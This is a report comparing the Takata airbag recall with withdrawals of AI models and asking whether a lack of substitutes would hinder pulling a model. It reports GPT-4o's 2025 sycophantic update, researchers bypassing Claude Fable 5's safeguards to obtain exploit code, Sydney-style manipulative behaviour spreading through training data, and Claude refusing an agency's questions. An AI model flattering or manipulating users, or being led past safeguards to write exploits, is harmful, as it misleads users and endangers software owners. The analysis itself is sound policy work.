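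The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of compulsion. The Australian figure comes from the industry and may count scrapped or untraceable cars as complete. The recall there was also about one sixteenth the size of the American one. According to CarAdvice's *Takata*, at least one carmaker, Mazda, had already repaired 91.7 percent of its recalled cars when the industry asked for registration bans, and it said the rest were extremely difficult to reach. A ban could therefore have raised Mazda's rate by at most about eight percentage points, though that gain would have come from owners whom letters had not persuaded.

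Nissan supported a ban in Australia because it saw no other way to guarantee that a car was either repaired or off the road. Japan similarly refuses roadworthiness certificates to cars with certain unrepaired Takata airbags, so the owner learns of the problem at the inspection. Cyprus went further on December 1, 2026, when it revoked the certificates of 79 BMWs as soon as their recall began, according to Cyprus Mail's *79 BMW vehicles recalled over defective Takata airbags* (2026).

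California already requires owners to have emissions recall repairs done before they renew their registration, and Honda says that more than 90 percent of these recalls are complete within two years. Honda has promoted the same rule for safety recalls since at least 2014. It has an interest in doing so, because the rule would shift some responsibility for unfinished recalls from carmakers to owners. But the high completion rate is plausible, given that a notice alone at an emissions test led more than half of owners to get their Takata inflators replaced.

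Federal officials have mostly limited themselves to informing owners. NHTSA paid for a two-year pilot in which Maryland told people about open recalls when they registered their cars. In a report to Congress on completion rates, NHTSA also discusses a registration requirement, which it lists alongside loan cars and mobile repairs.

### Eric Green's appeal to the states

Eric Green, the trustee of the victims' fund, asked the states in December 2026 to make the repair mandatory. Takata Airbag Tort Compensation Fund's *Takata Airbag Compensation Fund Trustee Calls for Redoubled Efforts* (2026) quotes him as saying the airbags "continue to kill and maim innocent and unaware drivers." He also wrote to the heads of 19 carmakers, urging them to find the current drivers of resold cars. EconoTimes identified no state or territory that had adopted his proposal.

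The car news site ClubAlfa reported that Green's fund expects well over 100 more claims in the next five years. The site described the remaining drivers as disproportionately young, elderly, poor or non-English-speaking, and said communication was a bigger obstacle than parts. Because his fund pays the victims, Green knows about the injuries directly and has a financial reason to want fewer of them.

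His proposal would reach many people whom letters have not reached. If owners of all 4.8 million vehicles had to get a repair within one year, dealers would have to handle about 400,000 cars a month. They replaced about 625,000 inflators a month in 2019, so they should be able to manage the work. The supply of parts is less certain, because carmakers would need replacements for many models that are 15 or 20 years old, and suppliers may no longer be making all of them.

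A registration rule therefore needs an exception for owners who cannot get a part. Otherwise, they could lose the use of their cars because of a shortage they did not cause. Honda's Rick Schostek included this exception when he proposed such a rule in 2014. It is still relevant because Honda announced its latest recall without saying when parts would be available.

The rule would also be hard on owners who cannot easily get to a dealer, and some would probably drive unregistered instead. Repairs at home and loan cars would reduce both problems, though the rule would still do little about cars whose registration has already lapsed. If home repairs and loan cars are provided, there is a good case for making repairs compulsory, because manufacturers and regulators have tried persuasion for more than ten years and the remaining drivers are the ones it reaches least.

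### Deaths after parts became available

NHTSA's total of 28 US deaths does not separate people who were waiting for a part from people whose part was already available. The crash dates only partly show who belonged to each group.

In February 2022 an airbag killed the driver of a 2002 Honda Accord in Bowling Green, Kentucky, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Cars of this model and year were in Group 1, so parts were due almost six years before the crash. Two more people died in Arizona in August and September 2020. By then the parts deadline had passed for every group except Group 12, which covered cars with an interim remedy outside the hottest zone. So a part was probably available in all three cases.

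The true number is probably higher, because NHTSA confirmed 18 of the 28 deaths after May 2016. However, some of those crashes happened before then, and a few of the cars may not have been under recall at the time. The shortage may not explain all of the first ten deaths either. Eight of them occurred in 2001 to 2003 Hondas and Acuras, and Honda had started to recall some of these cars years before parts ran short.

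## What replaced AI systems that were withdrawn or suspended

Since 2023, companies and governments have withdrawn or suspended widely used AI systems several times. Users could usually switch to another system at once, often an older one from the same company. But OpenAI brought back a model in August 2025 because some customers did not accept its replacement. In 2026, the US government also allowed six months to phase out Anthropic's models, probably because agencies could not replace them immediately.

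All these systems are language models, which generate text and computer code, or chatbots built on them. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT, and its competitor Anthropic makes Claude. Most people use such models over the internet, so the company that runs a model can change or remove it for everyone without changing anything on their computers.

| System withdrawn | By whom and why | Notice | Main substitute | How long it lasted |
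|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, April 2023 | data protection authority; privacy | a day at most | other coding tools, or ChatGPT through evasion tools | about four weeks |
| Update to GPT-4o, April 2025 | OpenAI; safety | none | previous version of GPT-4o | permanent |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | OpenAI; commercial | none | GPT-5 | about a day, for paying users |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | OpenAI; commercial | 15 days | GPT-5.2 | permanent in ChatGPT |
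| Anthropic's models in the US government, February 2026 | President Trump; political dispute over terms of use | up to six months | models from xAI, Google and others | Pentagon ban still in force in November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Anthropic, after a government order; security | none | Claude Opus 4.8 and other models | 18 to 19 days |

### The flattering version of GPT-4o

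On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version was too eager to please users. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI treated this as a possible safety problem, partly because many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

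By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had recognized the problem. Late that night, as a stopgap, it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable. Free users got the old version first, and chief executive Sam Altman said on Tuesday that he hoped to finish with paying users later that day, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users, and the faulty version had been in full use for about four days.

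The previous version was an easy substitute because people had been using it until that week. They lost the improvements OpenAI had intended, including better use of memory and more recent data. They had no notice of the rollback, and OpenAI had not drawn attention to the update, so some may never have known that their model had changed twice.

Most of the delay was the time OpenAI took to recognize the defect. It had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. The new version did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small trial group liked it. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway.

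### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. On the same day, it gave Mythos 5 to a small number of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Mythos 5 has the same underlying model as Fable 5 but fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government applied export controls to both.

The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, even inside the United States. It also covered Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Appwrite's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 access suspended*. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models remained available.

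Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) traces the order to a report by researchers at Amazon. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then gave the exploit task to eight other models, including several older Claude models and two from OpenAI, and all eight could produce the same demonstration.

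If Anthropic's tests are right, the suspension did little to reduce the specific risk described in Amazon's report, because users could get the same help from the substitutes. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, and its post only summarizes the tests. Anthropic also says that US government researchers tested the safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

Most customers probably lost little in those weeks, because Fable 5 had been available for only three days and few could have come to depend on it. Mythos 5 was harder to replace, since Anthropic claims that no other model is as good at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26, four days before it lifted the controls. They may have needed it more than other customers did, but it was also easier to check the identity of a few American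 organizations.

The controls ended on June 30, after 18 days, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own platforms on July 1. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, counts 19 days and notes that customers who used the models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer.

Nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a lack of substitutes shortened the suspension. During those weeks, the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers instead. A lasting drawback is that the classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

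The administration was already in court with Anthropic over the dispute described below, so security may not have been its only motive. But the order followed a specific report about a safeguard, and the government lifted the order after Anthropic changed that safeguard. The case is therefore closer to a safety withdrawal than to a political one.

### GPT-4o, removed twice

OpenAI introduced GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without warning. GPT-5 consisted of a reasoning model, a faster but less capable model, and a router that chose between them for each question, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI restores GPT-4o access in ChatGPT after user complaints* (2025). Users therefore lost a familiar model and some control over which model answered.

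GPT-5 was ready to replace GPT-4o on the first day, and OpenAI described it as its most advanced model, but many users objected. Some had built their work routines around GPT-4o, and several told Altman that GPT-5 felt "dumber," according to Windows Report's *OpenAI to Bring Back GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash*. Goldman's *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (2025) reports that others had lost a model they treated as a friend or therapist.

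OpenAI reversed its decision a day after the switch, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI Revives GPT-4o After GPT-5 Backlash, Restores Choice for Plus Users*. By August 12, GPT-4o was again a standard option on all paid plans, which started at $20 a month. Free users did not get it back, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's Sam Altman brings back GPT-4o and boosts GPT-5 limits*. VentureBeat reported that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

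GPT-4o's return is the clearest case of a withdrawal reversed because users lacked a substitute, although GPT-5 could presumably do most of the same tasks. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some paying users preferred GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style and needed more time to move work such as generating creative ideas. OpenAI was free to restore the model because it had removed it for business reasons, not because of a regulator or a known danger.

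The second removal of GPT-4o lasted. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would retire the model from ChatGPT on February 13. By then it had responded to the complaints by making GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 more helpful with creative ideas and letting users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the answers sounded. Only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day.

That figure makes the remaining demand look smaller than it was. Free users had been unable to choose GPT-4o since August, so its share among users who could choose it must have been higher. ChatGPT had more than 700 million users when GPT-5 came out. If the percentage applies to a user base of that size, about 700,000 people were still choosing GPT-4o, or fewer if it applies only to daily users.

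Fifteen days is not "plenty of notice" for a company that has to retest its work with another model. But users had been able to try the newer models for six months, and the retirement did not affect the API, through which other companies' software uses OpenAI's models. For later retirements, business and university customers could switch on some older models during a limited transition period, according to OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users*.

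Some users still did not accept the replacement. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported on people who were making their own copies of the chatbot before the deadline, which the API would have made fairly easy. Those who moved to GPT-5.1 instead had to move again when OpenAI retired that model from ChatGPT on March 11, less than four weeks after GPT-4o (OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*).

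### The US government's order against Anthropic

In early 2026 the Pentagon wanted Claude for "all lawful uses." Anthropic asked for two exceptions, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon said it had no interest in either but insisted on unlimited access, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

On February 27, about an hour before the Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic to give way, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE" using the company's technology. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) reported that he also announced a six-month phase-out. Shortly after the deadline, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would keep it from working with the military or its contractors.

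News reports differed on who had six months to phase out Anthropic's technology. The Philadelphia Inquirer wrote that most agencies had to stop at once and only the Pentagon had more time. Nextgov's *Trump directs government to ‘immediately cease’ using Anthropic technology* (2026) described a phase-out for both classified and civilian users.

Defense and national security agencies had reportedly used Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations. Commerce Department staff used it to write analytical reports, and the Idaho National Laboratory was testing it for coding, according to FedScoop.

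The delay in removing Anthropic's tools was probably due to a lack of ready substitutes. Nextgov noted that Hegseth had not explained why a supply-chain risk could stay on classified networks for another six months, and cited a Defense One report that replacing the tools might take several months or longer. Trump threatened Anthropic with civil and criminal consequences if it did not help with the phase-out, so he evidently expected agencies to need its cooperation. NHTSA similarly needed Takata to keep making parts after penalizing the company.

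The Pentagon had other suppliers available. In July 2025, it had signed contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic and three other American AI companies. By May 1, 2026, nine weeks after Trump's order, it had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems, according to Harris and Cho in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. After such an agreement, staff still have to install the new models and adapt their work to them.

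The six months ended in late August, but it is unclear whether every agency had stopped using Claude by then. In October, the law firm Steptoe expected the Pentagon to press certain contractors to follow its earlier instructions to remove Claude from their systems, which suggests that some had not finished (*D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026)).

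Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because Hegseth had based it on two different laws.

| Date in 2026 | Step in the dispute |
|---|---|
| March 3 | Hegseth issues the formal designation, four days after announcing it |
| August | A federal court in California rejects the designation under one law |
| September 25 | A federal appeals court in Washington upholds it under the other, by two votes to one |
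| By October 15 | Anthropic asks the appeals court to reconsider |
| October 20 | Seventeen former national security officials support Anthropic's request |

The California court found that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. The appeals court considered the Pentagon's concern about reliability reasonable. Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible military operation would break its terms of use. The majority held that the second law did not require the government to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

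The majority also gave weight to Anthropic's ability to influence the model through training and updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). OpenAI had used the same kind of control to undo its faulty update within a day. A supplier's power to change a product remotely can be a reason for a military customer to avoid that product.

Anthropic was still contesting the ruling in mid-November. Former national security officials argued that the government could lose access to advanced AI if it excluded the company, and cited the Pentagon's continued interest in Anthropic's Claude Mythos model (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). They were arguing for one side, but the Pentagon's interest suggests that its other suppliers could not match everything Anthropic offered.

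### Programmers during Italy's ChatGPT ban

None of these cases included a measurement of how much work users lost. The best evidence on that question comes from an older case, Italy's ban on ChatGPT. The country's data protection authority announced the ban on March 31, 2023, and it took effect the next day. The authority argued that OpenAI had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train its models. It lifted the ban in late April, after OpenAI responded to its concerns.

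Two economists, David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, studied the effect on programmers who used GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They compared Italians with programmers in neighboring countries, before and after the ban:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (other countries after − other countries before)

Subtracting the change in the other countries removes the effect of anything common to all the countries, such as the approach of Easter. The result is reliable only if Italian programmers would otherwise have followed the same trend as programmers elsewhere.

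*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023), the first version of the study, covered about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France. Among users who listed an employer or other organization, the daily chance of publishing a release (a finished version of a program) fell by about half on the first two working days. The difference was not significant over the next three working days, so output seemed to have recovered.

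*The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) replaced the first version and reached a different conclusion. It added Spain, covered 36,358 users, and compared four working days before the ban with four after it. "Newer accounts" in the table were created in 2017 or later, which Kreitmeir and Raschky used as a sign of less experience.

| Version and group | Measure | Average level | Change in Italy | Relative change |
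|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, users with an organization | chance of a release per day | 2.4% | −1.2 points | −50% |
| 2024, all users | chance of any output per day | 23.1% | +0.6 points | not significant |
| 2024, all users | chance of closing an issue per day | 1.4% | −0.45 points | −32% |
| 2024, newer accounts | chance of any output per day | 23.4% | +1.9 points | +8% |
| 2024, older accounts | chance of closing an issue per day | 2.0% | −0.8 points | −39% |

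An issue is a reported bug or task, so the ban seems to have slowed some routine repair work. But less experienced programmers produced slightly more without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. The gain peaked two days after the ban and then shrank. The results in the last two rows are significant only at the 10 percent level, but the evidence for the increase in accepted changes is much stronger.

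ChatGPT's mistakes might explain why beginners did better without it. The economists cite an experiment in which 52 percent of its answers to 517 programming questions were wrong, and users overlooked the errors 39 percent of the time. Beginners would have been least able to spot them. ChatGPT may also have distracted them.

The 50 percent fall in the first version deserves little weight. It was the only significant result among eight comparisons of four measures in two groups. If the ban had no effect and the eight tests were independent, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5 percent level would be:

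1 − 0.95^8 = 34%

The tests overlap, so this is only a rough guide. The later results also depend somewhat on how the economists set up their model. When they left out separate time trends for Italy and the other countries, they found that overall output rose significantly during the ban.

Neither version of the study found a large, lasting loss, but one was unlikely because ChatGPT was less than five months old and programmers could still use GitHub Copilot, which completes code as they type. The study therefore cannot show what programmers would lose if they had to give up a tool they had relied on for years.

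Many Italians also looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, were 52 points above the level predicted from other EU countries, on a 100-point scale. Over the week, they averaged 21 points above the predicted level. Use of Tor bridges, hidden entry points to a network that conceals a user's location, rose by roughly 9 to 10 percent.

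Searches for VPNs fell back within days, perhaps because people had found one that worked, though some may have given up. Those who found one kept using the banned product itself. Employees were less free to do this at work, because many companies prohibit VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks.

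## Whether a lack of substitutes would limit an AI withdrawal

A lack of substitutes probably would not prevent the withdrawal of a single AI model today, because rival models and older versions could take over most of its work. Withdrawing a whole class of models would be much harder, since older software and people would have to fill the gap. The Takata recall suggests four conditions for a good substitute:

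- There is enough of it.
- It fits where the old product was.
- It does not have the same defect.
- Its supply does not depend on the product being withdrawn.

Replacement inflators in the Takata recall had four problems at one point or another. Factories made too few of them, a kit for one car did not fit another, interim replacements contained the same propellant as the recalled inflators, and competitors' inflators reached carmakers through Takata's assembly lines.

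### Enough computing capacity

A factory has to make every replacement inflator, and each one goes into a single car. An AI model is a set of files that its owner can copy to as many computers as the owner has. The specialized chips that run the model can run short, but chips that ran the withdrawn model can often run another one, so the withdrawal frees some of the capacity that the substitute needs.

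An example shows how much this matters. It uses invented figures:

- The withdrawn model handled 1 billion requests a day.
- Rivals handle 2 billion requests a day and have enough chips for 15 percent more, so they can take on another 300 million.
- Users send as many requests as before, and the rivals' models can do the work.

The number of requests that nobody can handle each day is:

shortfall = W − S − r × W

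W is the withdrawn model's workload, S is the rivals' spare capacity, and r is the share of that workload the freed chips can handle when they run a substitute.

| Use of the freed chips | r | Rivals' spare capacity | Handled on the freed chips | Shortfall per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 300 million | 0 | 700 million (70%) |
| They run a substitute that needs twice as much computing per request | 0.5 | 300 million | 500 million | 200 million (20%) |
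| They run a substitute that needs 25% more computing per request | 0.8 | 300 million | up to 800 million | none |

The shortfall disappears once the freed chips can handle 70 percent of the old workload. But daily totals don't show the busiest hours, when rivals have the least spare capacity.

Reuse is quickest when the provider loads one of its own older models. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o in 2025. A rival would first have to agree terms with whoever owns the chips and get its software running on them. Some providers now offer models optimized for their own infrastructure, according to *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025), a report by the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities. Such models might run less efficiently elsewhere, which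 would lower r. If the withdrawal also closed the provider's data centers, r would be zero.

Takata's backlog shrank by one each time a dealer fitted an inflator. An AI provider has to handle new requests every day, so a shortfall of 200 million requests a day would continue until someone added chips or users needed less computing. Users could reduce their needs fairly quickly by moving simple tasks to small language models, which the FSB notes take far less computing power.

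Engineers may be scarce too. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record that early that year, members of a British group of AI users, suppliers and regulators discussed how the concentration of computing capacity and specialist expertise could limit firms' response to a disruption. The minutes do not estimate how large the shortage might be.

### Fitting a substitute into existing work

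Someone who uses a chatbot to draft letters can switch to another within minutes. Much of the AI use in finance is still of this kind. In a 2024 Swiss survey cited by the Financial Stability Board, more than 90 percent of the financial institutions that used AI had chatbots from AI companies.

Replacing a model that a company has built into its software takes longer. Programmers may have written instructions that suit one model, connected it to databases and payment systems, and checked how it handles unusual cases. Another model can respond differently to the same instructions, so the programmers have to repeat much of this work. The FSB notes that AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision and connect to many business tools, could increase reliance on the companies that develop them. Large technology companies also bundle models with cloud computing, sometimes on terms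 that discourage customers from using a competitor's model.

Regulated companies have more to check. Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, told Parliament's Treasury Committee in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank issued principles in 2023 for managing the risks of banks' models, including AI models. Its supervisors have since discussed the independent validation of AI models with banks' chief risk officers. A bank that replaced its lending model overnight would have to shorten such checks or stop lending while it did them. Skipping them could hurt customers, because a badly calibrated model can wrongly refuse people a loan.

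Testing a replacement model can take longer than finding the computing capacity to run it. Suppose a bank uses the withdrawn model in 40 processes, each process needs two weeks of testing by one team, and the bank has four teams. Moving everything would take 20 weeks, even if a rival could supply unlimited capacity on the first day. Carmakers had the same problem when they had to adapt and validate a replacement inflator for each airbag module.

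Regulators know little about how long such changes take. The FSB surveyed financial authorities in early 2025 and received 28 responses. It found little evidence that the authorities were assessing in depth how easily AI services could be replaced. It suggested that they measure the cost and performance of competing services, the time and money needed to switch, and the number of competitive providers.

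The available figures mostly describe market concentration. When British financial firms named their model providers in 2024, the three most common accounted for 44 percent of the names, up from 18 percent in 2022. Other companies still made up more than half, and the figures do not show how much work each model did. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) from June report "limited alternatives" for models and computing, based on a survey within the members' professional network that may not be representative.

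### Defects that several models share

Interim inflators were safe for several years because their defect took time to develop, but a substitute AI model with the same flaw as the withdrawn one could be dangerous as soon as it was deployed.

Different companies' models can share a flaw. In early 2023 Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes behaved like an emotionally volatile and manipulative character called Sydney. Users published their conversations with it, and these became part of the training data for later models. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few lines of instructions were enough to produce similar behavior in other companies' models, including Meta's Llama 3.1. The harm was small, and developers now usually adjust their public models to prevent this behavior. But the case shows how a defect can spread through training data without anyone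 copying the model. In 2026 Anthropic likewise found that eight other models could perform the exploit task that had led to the suspension of Fable 5.

The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes how one unnoticed error in a shared open-source component or data library could lead many banks to misjudge risk and lend to the wrong borrowers. The Bank compares this to the collective mispricing of risk before the 2008 financial crisis. Switching to another bank's model would not help if that model contained the same component.

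A larger number of rivals therefore offers less protection than it seems to. Let c be the chance that a defect comes from something all the models share, q the chance that any one rival has the defect for its own reasons, and n the number of rivals. The chance that every rival has it is:

P = c + (1 − c) × q^n

With invented values of 20 percent for c and 30 percent for q, P is 22 percent with three rivals and about 20 percent with ten. P cannot fall below c, however many rivals there are.

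Older versions work well as substitutes when a recent update introduced the defect, as happened with the flattering version of GPT-4o. They are less useful when the defect comes from training data or methods that the developer has used for years.

### Withdrawing a whole class of models

If every advanced language model had the same dangerous flaw, rivals' spare capacity would not help. In the example above, unserved requests would rise from 1 billion to 3 billion a day. The chips would still be available, but there would be no acceptable advanced model to run on them.

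Some companies could return to older software. Algorithmic traders, for instance, already use established techniques such as decision trees, according to the Bank of England. But older software cannot replace a language model that summarizes documents or writes code. Most financial institutions could not build their own language model. The FSB says that the cost and the shortage of specialists often mean they must use an outside company's model or go without one.

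People would have to do the rest of the work, and they are the substitute most like replacement inflators because their supply can't be increased quickly. A model can be copied, but every new accountant or programmer needs years of training. Companies may also have fewer experienced people by then, because they cut jobs or stopped hiring beginners.

Suppose 100 people produced 100 reports a week before their company adopted an AI model that doubles what each person can do. The company cuts its staff to 60, who now produce 120 reports a week. If it then loses the model, output falls by half to 60, well below its level before AI, even if the staff have lost none of their skills. A company that had kept all 100 people would return to 100 reports. The model is equally useful in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the job cuts.

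### Developers that depend on their own models

Takata's competitors supplied replacement inflators, but Takata assembled the kits, so the repairs still depended on Takata. AI developers could face a similar problem if they need the withdrawn model to repair it or to build its replacement.

Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code Anthropic added to its codebase in May 2026, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. An automated Claude reviewer also checks proposed changes for bugs and security flaws. One employee had not personally written any code for about five months.

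Anthropic's staff could presumably still write code without Claude, but more slowly. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on its research teams, the median respondent reported producing about four times as much with the Mythos Preview model as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat lower. It also reports that engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

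Suppose a developer needs 20 working days to fix a withdrawn model, with 10 for coding and 10 for tests that AI cannot speed up. The table shows how long the fix would take if the developer had to use something other than that model for the coding.

| Help with coding | Coding time | Total repair time |
|---|---|---|
| The current model | 10 days | 20 days |
| An older model, half as fast | 20 days | 30 days |
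| No AI, a quarter as fast | 40 days | 50 days |

The delay would be tolerable if older models remained available, as they did when Anthropic suspended Fable 5. A developer might also be allowed to keep using the withdrawn model internally. That would be reasonable if the defect, such as a tendency to give users dangerous instructions, only affected the public. It would be a poor choice if the model might insert security flaws into code, because it would then be writing and reviewing its replacement.

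Withdrawing one developer's model should not slow its rivals much if they use their own models for coding. But the developer and its rivals share other suppliers. The FSB describes specialized chips as the most concentrated part of the AI supply chain, and three companies provide about three quarters of the cloud computing that British financial firms use. A defect in a model would not affect these suppliers, but a security breach at a large cloud company could shut down the model and several of its substitutes at the same time.

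### Would dependence make withdrawal too costly?

*Gradual Disempowerment* provides the best case that a lack of substitutes would limit an AI withdrawal. The paper is about humans losing influence over the economy, culture and the state. It does not directly estimate what a withdrawal would cost, but several steps of its argument apply.

Companies that insist on close human oversight lose business to companies that let AI make more decisions, so even cautious managers come under pressure to do the same. Employers and workers then invest less in skills that they expect AI to replace, sometimes before it can do the job, which makes further automation more necessary. In time, markets and legal rules may become too fast or too complicated for people to handle without AI. If a government withdrew a model at that point, it would disable systems that nobody could run by hand.

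Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that limits on AI would hold. The more value people have to give up under a limit, the more incentive they have to get around it. Countries that gave up the economic benefits of AI could fall behind those that did not. Both points apply to a withdrawal, and the rush for VPNs during Italy's ChatGPT ban shows that some users would try to get around one.

One argument that withdrawal will remain manageable is that users have usually been able to move to another model at once. The main exception, the US government's six-month phase-out of Claude, involved a customer with unusually demanding security requirements. Competition also supports this view, because the pressure on companies to adopt AI gives rival developers a reason to offer something similar.

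Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give users another option. The FSB says they can reduce dependence on particular providers, although proprietary models were still more capable and more widely used in 2025. In July of that year, six of the 25 highest-ranked language models on the public LMArena leaderboard had open-source licenses.

Not all important services depend on AI yet. In April 2026 Breeden wrote that financial firms had not adopted generative AI or AI agents in a way that would present systemic risk, but that the risk was likely to increase, possibly quickly.

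A simple comparison helps explain why both arguments can be right. Withdrawing a model is worthwhile when:

H > V − U

H is the expected harm from keeping the model in use for another day, V is the model's daily benefit, and U is the daily benefit of the best substitute. The values below are invented and have no particular unit.

| Situation | V | U | Harm needed to justify withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
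| Little dependence, one model withdrawn | 10 | 9 | more than 1 |
| Little dependence, whole class withdrawn | 10 | 8 | more than 2 |
| Heavy dependence, one model withdrawn | 100 | 90 | more than 10 |
| Heavy dependence, whole class withdrawn | 100 | 20 | more than 80 |

When good substitutes exist, withdrawing one model causes a fairly small loss even if people rely heavily on AI, though the loss grows with dependence. In the table, the substitute is 90 percent as good in both single-model rows, yet a regulator would have to tolerate ten times as much harm in the second row before a withdrawal was worthwhile. The threshold is far higher for withdrawing a whole class of models, because people have lost the skills and older systems they once used instead.

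The main disagreement is therefore about whether rivals will remain separate enough to count as substitutes, and whether companies will keep other ways of working. On present evidence, the optimistic view is more convincing for withdrawing a single model. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is stronger for withdrawing a whole class of models, and it will become stronger still if companies keep replacing staff.

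Whether a lack of substitutes would limit a withdrawal also depends on how steadily AI spreads. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such scenarios, points out that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. An early withdrawal could interrupt that progress by giving companies a reason to keep alternatives. Kulveit and colleagues write that it is still possible to intervene.

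### Legal powers to withdraw a model

Under Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act, the European Commission may, "where necessary and appropriate," request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many different tasks. It may also request measures to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk across the EU.

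The Commission's AI Office does these evaluations. It can ask for access to the model and its source code, according to the European Commission's *Article 92*, and may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission requests a measure. National authorities enforce most of the AI Act, but only the Commission enforces the rules for general-purpose models, as JD Supra's *The EU AI Act* explains. The Commission's power to request a withdrawal dates only from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 93*.

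Because a measure must be necessary and appropriate, the Commission seems able to consider whether users have a substitute. The option to restrict rather than withdraw also helps when substitutes are lacking, because the Commission could ask a provider to block the most dangerous uses at once and leave the others running until customers had moved. NHTSA had less choice because a defective inflator has no safe part that could stay in the car.

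Open-weight models would be the hardest to recall. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot delete copies that users have stored on theirs. It would have to find those users and persuade them to stop using the model, much as carmakers had to find the owners of old cars. Because users keep their copies, open-weight models are also useful substitutes when another model is withdrawn.

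The United Kingdom's Critical Third Parties regime addresses the disruption that follows when a service stops. It lets regulators oversee outside suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. The rules date from November 2024, but by April 2026 the Treasury had not designated any companies. The Treasury Committee wanted it to designate the major AI and cloud providers by the end of the year. The committee's chair, Meg Hillier, complained that the powers were "sitting unused," according to The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026). Breeden replied to the committee that Treasury officials were still gathering evidence for their decisions.

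### Preparing for a withdrawal

Most of the useful preparation has to happen before anyone finds a defect. The Financial Stability Board's consultation report *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) proposes twelve practices for financial institutions. They include managing supply chain concentration and planning for business continuity, according to a summary by the law firm Orrick (2026).

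The most practical step is to keep a second model ready and test it regularly on real tasks. A contract with another provider is not enough, because either model may have changed since anyone last checked. A fallback from a different developer is preferable because it is less likely to share a defect with the first model. For a simple task, older software or a written procedure for staff may be safer still. But companies should not keep a fallback for everything. The FSB warns that too many providers can make a firm's systems complex and hard to manage.

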